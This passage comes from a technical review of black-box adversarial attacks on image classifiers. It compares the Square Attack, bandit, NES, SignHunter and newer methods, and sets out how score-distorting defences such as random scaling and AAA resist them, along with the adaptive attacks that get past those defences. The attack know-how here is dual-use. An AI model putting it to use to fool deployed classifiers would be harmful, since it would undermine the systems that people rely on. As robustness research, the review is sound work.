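The first term is the benefit from the slope and the second is the possible loss from curvature. For the first term to be larger when steps are short, some proposals must have a component along the gradient, whatever its direction. The proof therefore requires E|⟨δ, v⟩| to be at least a fixed multiple of the step size times ‖v‖ for every vector v. If the step size is proportional to 1/√T, the smallest expected gradient norm over T queries then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

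Squares with one sign per channel violate this requirement. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, every 2 × 2 square contains two values of each sign, so the values cancel and the slope along the proposal is zero. The paper gives this direction as (−1)^(kl), where k is the row and l the column, but the exponent should be k + l. With kl, every 2 × 2 square would contain three values of +1 and one of −1, which do not cancel.

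The same cancellation happens for any even side length. If the side length is odd, one value is left over. In a square 35 pixels wide, all but one of the 1,225 checkerboard values cancel, so the search can detect the gradient in principle, but only barely.

When every value has an independent sign, no gradient can cancel against all combinations of signs, so the requirement holds. This variant took 153 queries in the ablation. Even for this variant, the theorem describes a simplified attack. It omits the perturbation bound, assumes steps that get shorter as the planned number of queries grows, and guarantees a small gradient, which does not necessarily mean a misclassification.

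The faster version lacks the guarantee but responds strongly to gradients that keep their sign over large regions. Both it and tiling would be bad choices against a classifier with checkerboard gradients.

### Stripes that break the low-frequency rule

The striped start reduced the median of the final attack from 26 to 11 queries and the mean from 91 to 73, although it seems to contradict the low-frequency prior because neighbouring columns have unrelated colours. When the attack changed scattered pixels, the striped start reduced the median from 132 to 48 but left the mean almost unchanged. Stripes mainly speed up the attack on easy images. On VGG-16-BN the median is 1 query, so at least half of the successful attacks needed only the first striped image.

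The stripes are constant from top to bottom, so their vertical frequency is zero. From left to right they are random, and their squared length is spread evenly over all horizontal frequencies. A DCT subspace with r = 1/8 would therefore keep about an eighth of that squared length, compared with a sixty-fourth for ordinary pixel noise. An attacker restricted to that subspace could not start from these stripes.

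Like the other priors, the stripes concentrate the perturbation in few dimensions. In each channel of a 224-pixel image, pixel noise is spread over 50,176 waves and vertical stripes over only 224, so a typical wave in the stripes has about 15 times the amplitude. If the network is sensitive to some of these waves, the stripes give them much more amplitude than pixel noise does. Such sensitivity would fit the Fourier studies, in which networks reacted strongly to particular waves well above the lowest frequencies.

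The other starting perturbations in the ablation show that smoothness does not determine how well a start works. Starting with random squares, which are much smoother than stripes, took a mean of 90 queries, practically the same as a random start. Horizontal stripes took 83, which is 10 more than vertical stripes. That gap is several times the variation between random seeds, and Andriushchenko and colleagues do not explain it.

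### Where random search did not win

The results are less one-sided under the ℓ2 bound of 5. The table again lists Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Attack | Failure rate (%) | Mean queries | Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with memory and tiles | 9.8 / 6.8 / 10.2 | 1,486 / 939 / 511 | 2,320 / 1,555 / 1,479 |
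| SimBA-DCT | 35.5 / 12.7 / 7.9 | 651 / 582 / 452 | 3,970 / 1,778 / 1,206 |
| Square Attack | 7.1 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 1,100 / 616 / 377 | 1,732 / 682 / 454 |

On ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT used fewer queries on average than the Square Attack (582 against 616), but it failed on 12.7% of the images, compared with 0.7% for the Square Attack. On the images that all three attacks solved, SimBA-DCT averaged 563 queries and the Square Attack 287. SimBA-DCT stops improving once its perturbation reaches the bound, because it can't undo earlier steps.

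Targeted attacks are a more serious exception. For these, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with the standard classification loss. They suspect the margin loss works badly because the target class's strongest competitor keeps changing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so successive changes to the image partly cancel each other. All results are for Inception v3, with a limit of 100,000 queries under ℓ∞ and 60,000 under ℓ2.

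| Attack | Bound | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with memory and tiles | ℓ∞ | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| SignHunter | ℓ∞ | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Block search | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| CMA-ES on tiles | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Square Attack | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| Bandit with memory and tiles | ℓ2 | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| SimBA-DCT | ℓ2 | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
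| Square Attack | ℓ2 | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

Under ℓ∞ the Square Attack was still the best method, but its lead over the next best shrank to a factor of 1.5. Under ℓ2 it failed on a third of the images, while the bandit failed on a quarter. If each failure counts as 60,000 queries, the Square Attack averaged about 33,300 queries and the bandit about 30,200. The ℓ2 test covered only 200 images, so the bandit failed on just 18 fewer. This result still agrees with those of Reza and colleagues, whose low-frequency boundary attack also beat the Square Attack most clearly on targeted ℓ2 attacks.

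Random search is probably less suited than gradient estimation to targeted ℓ2 attacks because the ℓ2 norm limits the total perturbation across the image. Under ℓ∞, changing one square doesn't reduce the perturbation allowed elsewhere, whereas under ℓ2 every improvement in one window erases the perturbation in another. A targeted attack needs to keep many small improvements at once. A gradient estimate adjusts all pixels together and can distribute the allowed perturbation among them.

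Random search can also fall behind when queries are very few. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) reports results on an undefended ResNet-50 with the small bound ε = 4/255. After 100 iterations, 50.1% of images were misclassified under SignHunter and 47.6% under the Square Attack. After 1,000 iterations, the Square Attack was ahead at 84.6%, compared with 80.8% for SignHunter and 72.0% for the block search.

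### Proposals other than squares

If proposals matter this much, better ones should save more queries. Oe and colleagues fit the regions to the image by dividing it into superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They flip the sign of the perturbation in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time. After trying every superpixel once, they divide the image into about four times as many. On the undefended ResNet-50, this attack reached a success rate of 87.3% after 1,000 iterations, 2.6 percentage points higher than the Square Attack.

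They also compared differently shaped regions, using the same search method on a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks. Regions that were both compact and uniform in colour gave the highest success rates. Colour boundaries in a photograph thus seem to provide some information about where the gradient changes sign, which randomly placed squares don't use.

An attacker can also learn which changes random search should try. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) trains the distribution from which these changes are drawn, aiming to apply it to classifiers and images not seen in training. Krone and colleagues instead learn during the attack on each image, with no training in advance. They fit a small neural network to all queries made so far to predict the loss for any perturbation, then shift the distribution of new perturbations towards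 those with a high predicted loss. This takes 160 training updates per query, but the updates require no additional queries.

On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Krone and colleagues' attack took 107 queries on average and the Square Attack took 147, and both succeeded on all 9,498 images. Tuning their settings on this network may have helped their result. On Inception v3, their attack needed slightly more queries than the Square Attack's mean of 221. For ImageNet, they search for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it, so their attack also relies on a coarse grid.

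*STROKE*, by Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), uses structured proposals under a different constraint, where the attacker may change pixels by any amount but should cover only about 1% or 2% of the image. Each proposal is a thin rectangle, for example 24 × 2 pixels, with a random position, angle and colour. The attack first adds rectangles one at a time, keeping the best of 25 candidates for each. Once the average coverage over all attacked images reaches the limit, it removes one rectangle at a time and tries 25 replacements, keeping a replacement only if it improves the objective.

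In a rerun on ResNet-50 with a nominal coverage of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of the images, and Patch-RS, a random search over a single connected patch, succeeded on 92.4%. STROKE used a mean of 796 queries and Patch-RS 1,557, with each failure counted as 10,000. The comparison is not entirely even, because STROKE's limit applies to the average over a batch, so a single image may exceed it, whereas Patch-RS has a fixed limit for each image.

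Replacing rectangles matters most when they can cover only a small part of the image. With rectangles of 18 × 2 pixels and 1% coverage, adding rectangles without replacing any succeeded on 64.0% of the images, and replacing rectangles afterwards raised this to 84.6%. At 2% coverage, replacement raised the success rate only from 95.6% to 99.4%.

The best shape is less clear. On ResNet-50, attacks using circles needed a mean of 742 queries, compared with 799 for rectangles of 18 × 2 pixels and 1,485 for squares of 6 × 6 pixels. The circles and squares have very similar shapes and almost the same area, so the twofold gap probably has some other cause.

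## How the savings depend on the model, the defence and the query budget

The 2018–2020 rankings come mostly from tests on three convolutional ImageNet classifiers, with accurate scores and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Newer tests change each of these conditions. Random search still leads on ordinary classifiers under an ℓ∞ bound, but its lead is much smaller on small images, and distorted scores can make most of its otherwise successful attacks fail.

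### New figures for the old attacks

In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues ran the attacks on four undefended convolutional networks, using code from the BlackboxBench benchmark. They set ε = 0.05 and allowed 10,000 queries. ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet photographs, and the other three networks classify CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives the failure rate and the mean number of queries per success.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 |
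|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.7% / 1,406 | 0.5% / 347 | 1.0% / 548 | 0% / 395 |
| Bandit with memory and tiles | 0.4% / 428 | 0% / 213 | 0% / 338 | 0% / 210 |
| SignHunter | 0% / 314 | 0% / 213 | 0% / 274 | 0% / 282 |
| Square Attack | 0% / 74 | 0% / 115 | 0% / 261 | 0% / 119 |

The ranking of the attacks on ImageNet has not changed, and the Square Attack's mean of 74 queries is almost the same as the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for ResNet-50. But the gaps between the attacks have changed. SignHunter needed 1.8 times as many queries as the Square Attack in the older test and 4.2 times as many in this one, while the bandit attack went from 10 times as many to 5.8. Differences in settings and code probably account for much of this.

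On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack's lead over NES shrinks from a factor of 19 to between 2 and 3.3, and its lead over SignHunter on VGG-16 is only 5%. The bandit's saving over NES also shrinks, from a factor of 3.3 to between 1.6 and 1.9. A CIFAR-10 image has 49 times fewer pixel values than a 224×224 photograph, so an attack without a prior is much less disadvantaged, and adding a prior helps less.

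A looser bound helps some attacks more than others. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled ε to 0.1 on ResNet-50, the mean number of queries fell from 74 to 20 for the Square Attack and from 428 to 207 for the bandit attack, but only from 314 to 251 for SignHunter, which then needed more queries than the bandit attack. All three succeeded on every image.

Under an ℓ2 bound, the Square Attack failed more often than the bandit attack on all three networks tested. The last column is calculated from the other two.

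| Network and ℓ2 bound | Failure rate, bandit / Square | Mean queries, bandit / Square | Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), 5 | 0.5% / 1.5% | 2,308 / 1,264 | 2,349 / 1,393 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), 1 | 1.2% / 2.2% | 961 / 830 | 1,073 / 1,029 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10), 1 | 1.9% / 3.8% | 1,464 / 2,054 | 1,628 / 2,354 |

On VGG-16, gradient estimation with priors beat random search in an untargeted attack. Random search seems to have an advantage under ℓ2 only on large images.

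Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, report that the 2025 version of BlackboxBench ranks the Square Attack as the strongest score-based attack. They used only the Square Attack because, in their first trials, the bandit attack and SignHunter were too weak to give useful results.

The ranking reverses when the attacker searches a different space. Chen and colleagues' 2026 diffusion attack changes the internal representation of an image generator and sets no limit on the final change in pixels. They tested it on eleven ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy on unaltered images averaged 89.4%. The table gives the average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. ZO-signSGD is related to NES but measures each direction from one side only.

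| Attack | At most 360 queries per image | At most 720 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandit | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that, with so few queries, it is better to change all coordinates at once. The size of the space may matter too. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels by four numbers, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 3,136 numbers, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values. The generator already reduces the number of dimensions, as tiling does, so NES loses little by having no spatial prior of its own.

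### Dilated convolutions and vision transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues attributed the success of squares to the compact filters in a network's first layer. A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the pixels that a filter reads, which should make compact squares less suitable. Yet on networks with dilated convolutions, the Square Attack needed a mean of 48 to 86 queries, about the same as on an ordinary ResNet-50. The usual designs dilate only the later layers, so the first-layer filters remain compact, which weakens this evidence against the explanation.

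Vision transformers differ more in architecture. ViT-B/16, a widely used one, cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, applies the same linear map to each, and then combines information across all patches. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) attacked ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. The Square Attack failed on 0.5% of images on ResNet-50 and 2.1% on the transformer, while the bandit attack failed on 13.0% and 23.5%. The transformer was harder for both attacks, but the Square Attack was more successful on both models.

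When the Square Attack succeeded on this ResNet-50, it used 134 queries on average. Dashtbani and colleagues measured an average of 74 for the same architecture and bound, although their higher query limit should have raised the mean. Different weights or images may explain the gap.

Fu and colleagues ran the Square Attack with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries on images that each network had classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.6% on WideResNet-50 and 3.1% on RegNet-Y, both convolutional networks, and to 15.1% on MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with attention between patches. But attention alone does not make a network hard to attack. In the test by Chen and colleagues, at 360 queries, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, withstood the Square Attack best, with an accuracy of 58.5%, compared with 36.8% for the attention-based ViT-B and 38.3% for ResNet-50. These networks also differ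 in training and in accuracy on ordinary images, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of architecture.

Because a transformer's patches are fixed, squares other than those in the published schedule might work better against it. A 50-pixel square always contains at least four complete patches. An 18-pixel square contains one only if it lines up with the patch grid to within two pixels in both directions, which happens at about 3.5% of positions. After 1,000 steps, the squares are too small to contain any. If covering complete patches helps against a transformer, as covering complete filter windows seems to help against a convolutional network, the attack would work better with squares that are aligned with the grid and stay at least 16 pixels wide for longer. Javeri and colleagues used the ordinary squares, so their result does not test this.

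### Masked gradients and AutoAttack

Some networks resist gradient-based attacks only because their gradients are uninformative near the original image, a problem known as gradient masking. The clearest example in tests of these attacks is the MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, on which SignHunter did badly under an ℓ2 bound of 2.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this network still classified 75.8% of images correctly under SimBA and 32.4% under the bandit attack, but only 2.4% under the Square Attack.

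For example, suppose the network responds to a pixel's brightness v only through max(0, v − 0.3), so it ignores brightness below 0.3. This helps against a training attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.3, since most MNIST pixels are almost black or white. For a black pixel, a test change of 0.01 or 0.2 leaves the score unchanged, so the attacker measures a slope of zero and learns nothing. A change of 0.5 exceeds the threshold and changes the score.

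Under an ℓ2 bound, it matters how the attacker distributes the perturbation over the image. A perturbation of length 2.5 stays below the threshold everywhere if it is spread evenly, but if it is concentrated in a 5 × 5 window, it changes each pixel there by 0.5. The ℓ2 version of the Square Attack moves length into such windows and compares the scores before and after the whole move, so a flat region around the original image does not stop it. The bandit attack fooled the real network on most images, so the network's gradients cannot have been entirely flat.

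For this reason the Square Attack became part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020 for measuring robustness. The set also includes three attacks that use the model's weights. Two are forms of projected gradient ascent, and the third, FAB, looks for the nearest decision boundary. An image counts as robust only if all the attacks fail on it. If only the Square Attack succeeds, masked gradients are a likely cause.

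AutoAttack is still used on new kinds of network. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) ran it with default settings on networks that learn curves instead of fixed weights, and also ran the Square Attack, SimBA and NES separately. They list a verification-based attack as part of AutoAttack, but the standard version has none. The three defence papers of 2026 also use the Square Attack as the basis for their adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a particular defence.

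### Filters that remove fine detail

A defender can also filter each image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. JPEG splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies a cosine transform to each block and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size set for its frequency. In the standard brightness table at medium quality, the step is 16 for the constant component and 99 for the highest frequency.

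An attacker could brighten a plain grey block, whose coefficients are already multiples of their quantisation steps, by 4 of the 255 brightness levels. The constant coefficient would rise by 8 × 4 = 32, exactly two steps, so compression would preserve the whole change. If the attacker instead adds and subtracts 4 in a checkerboard pattern, the change has the same Euclidean length, but compression removes all of it. The highest-frequency coefficient changes the most, by about 26. That is less than half of its step of 99, so it rounds back to zero, as do all the other coefficients that changed.

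JPEG compression largely preserves perturbations from the low-frequency search space. With r = 1/8, the highest-frequency wave in that space has less than half a cycle per 8-pixel block, so most of its amplitude falls into the coefficients that JPEG rounds most finely.

Bit-depth reduction, a second filter, rounds pixel values to a few brightness levels. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart, so a change of 4 steps moves only about one pixel in nine to another level. If the attacker brightens a textured region of 50 × 50 pixels by 4 steps, about 275 pixels move up a level, and the region's average brightness still rises by about 4 steps. In a 7 × 7 window, only five or six pixels change level, so rounding badly distorts a pattern that depends on the window's details. The filter also hides small test changes from an attacker who estimates gradients, because most pixels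 round to the same level as before.

In 2018, Guo and colleagues tested the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, with low-frequency noise. It got past defences that transform the image, even when the attacker knew neither the model nor the defence.

### Noisy, rescaled and misleading scores

Other defences disturb the scores that the attacker measures. The defender adds random noise to the input or to the raw class scores, or multiplies all the raw scores by a single random factor, redrawn for each query. Multiplication keeps the classes in the same order, so the prediction doesn't change. The next table gives the success rates that Dashtbani and colleagues measured on ResNet-50, again with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries.

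| Defence | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 97.0% | 53.2% | 64.5% | 85.9% |
| Score noise | 78.4% | 82.3% | 76.5% | 87.8% |
| Random factor, 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 24.5% | 59.6% |
| Random factor, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 48.5% |

NES is the slowest of these attacks on an undefended network, but it succeeds most often against the widest range of factors and against input noise. It measures many directions before each step, and random errors are as likely to raise a measured slope as to lower it, so they partly cancel. Any remaining error spoils only one step, because NES takes new measurements before the next. It is slow, however, with a mean of 2,651 queries per success under the widest range.

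The bandit, by contrast, carries its errors from step to step in the latent vector. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, factors between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced the bandit's success rate from 100% to 1.6%, while NES still reached 73.0%. The bandit's few successes took 4.4 queries on average, so it either succeeded almost immediately or failed. On ImageNet under the ℓ2 bound, the bandit still succeeded on 65.8% of images, though with a mean of 7,866 queries, while the Square Attack succeeded on only 12.3%.

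In accept-or-discard search, one lucky reading can block later progress. Suppose the true margin is −2 and the random factor lies between 0.5 and 10. A query that draws 0.5 returns −1, which the attacker stores as the value to beat. If a later change raises the true margin to −1.5, the returned score exceeds −1 only when the new factor is below 0.67, which happens in less than 2% of queries. Otherwise the attacker discards the improvement. Under the widest range of factors, the Square Attack's successes on ResNet-50 took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without a defence, which suggests that hardly any came after the search had stalled. SignHunter is affected more, probably because it tries each group only once and can revise a wrong decision only in smaller pieces.

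Averaging repeated queries reduces random errors but increases the number of queries proportionally. In Square Attacks on ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 proposals, using ten queries per proposal raised the success rate from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise, but only from 40.5% to 55.5% against scaling by factors between 0.5 and 10. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test an attacker who chooses a loss unaffected by a common factor, so these figures may overstate how well the defence works.

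Averaging cannot remove misleading scores, because they are not random. AAA, a defence from 2022, reshapes the returned margin into a wave, so that progress looks like a setback over part of each interval. An attacker can respond by reversing the search direction whenever progress stops. With this tactic, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the Square Attack's success rate against AAA on ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the mean number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

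Fu and colleagues designed their defence to resist such reversals. They divide the margin into intervals and, within each, alternate between two narrow sets of values. A better image gets a better score in one set and a worse score in the other. Once the search lands on a favourable value in the second set, real improvements within that interval look worse, and reversing direction only swaps the roles of the two sets. After a Square Attack with 2,500 queries, WideResNet-50's accuracy was 72.3% with the defence and 1.6% without it.

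The most effective adaptive attack in their comparison used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape such traps. It reduced the defended network's accuracy to 60.9%. On the undefended network, however, annealing only reduced accuracy to 58.1%, while the ordinary attack reduced it to 1.6%. Annealing is a weak attack with or without the defence, so the 60.9% may be due more to that weakness than to the defence.

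Javeri and colleagues instead choose the returned probabilities so that their gradient is at an angle θ to the true one. A very small step in a random direction then changes the observed and true scores in opposite directions with probability θ/180°. At 50°, a typical angle in their ImageNet measurements, random search would misjudge 28% of such steps. An attacker who estimates the gradient would consistently move in a direction 50° off the true one, but would still make 64% (cos 50°) of the normal progress per step.

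Neither effect seems large enough to explain the measured protection. On ResNet-18 the mean angle was only 25–28°, yet the defence reduced the Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7%. The Square Attack takes full-size steps and compares stored scores, so distorted scores can stop it from progressing even where the angle is small. Its remaining successes took 11 queries on average, which fits that explanation.

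Their theorem on gradient estimation does not settle the question either, because it gives only an upper limit on the size of the gradient that remains after the attack. A defence that raises this limit does not guarantee that the attacker does worse. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the analysis of an earlier defence, which needed a lower limit. The sign-error result is a lower limit, but it subtracts a correction that grows with the step length and the number of pixel values, so it may guarantee nothing for full-size steps.

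More queries help much less once a defence has trapped the search. When Dashtbani and colleagues raised the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries, the attack success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4% against input noise of 0.01, but only from 44.5% to 46.2% against factors between 0.5 and 1,000.

### The first 200 queries

What an attack achieves in its first 200 queries depends largely on how far it can move the image. With the ImageNet settings of Dashtbani and colleagues, NES makes 60 queries before each step and then moves every pixel by 0.005. It can therefore take at most three steps in 200 queries, changing a pixel by no more than 0.015, and needs at least 600 queries to reach the bound of 0.05. The bandit moves pixels by 0.01 per step and makes only two queries for each, so it can reach the bound in 10 queries, although in a poor direction. The Square Attack starts at the bound, which helps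 to explain its very low medians.

Accuracy matters more later in the attack. When Chen and colleagues doubled the limit from 360 to 720 queries, the remaining classification accuracy fell by 48% under NES, 36% under the Square Attack and 11% under SimBA. Two tests on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks with an ℓ2 bound of 1 suggest the same pattern, though they used different trained networks and images. At 1,000 queries, Javeri and colleagues measured success rates of 87.8% for the Square Attack and 82.7% for the bandit attack. At 10,000 queries, Dashtbani and colleagues measured 97.8% for the Square Attack and 98.8% for the bandit attack.

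Bayesian optimisation is designed for very small query budgets. The attacker fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of all queries so far. The model assumes that similar perturbations have similar losses, and it predicts the loss of any untried perturbation along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The attacker chooses the next query by favouring perturbations with promising predicted losses and high uncertainty, then refits the model. Rejected proposals therefore help to choose later queries, unlike in random search.

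The method needs a low-dimensional space, because in 150,000 dimensions nearly all perturbations are far from every earlier query and the model can predict nothing useful about them. Attackers therefore search a coarse grid, for example 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 values, and enlarge the result, which brings back the spatial prior and its ceiling. Computation time also limits the method, because fitting an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of queries. A fit to 10,000 queries takes 125,000 times as long as a fit to 200. The 2026 comparisons do not include the method, so it is uncertain how it compares with current versions of the Square Attack.

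BruSLeAttack uses Bayesian updating to learn from earlier queries which pixel positions matter. It may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues on 200 ImageNet images, it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 every time, with a mean of 425 queries when it could change 100 pixels and 160 when it could change 300. A defence using random factors between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced its success rate to 37.3% with 100 pixels and 60.8% with 300.
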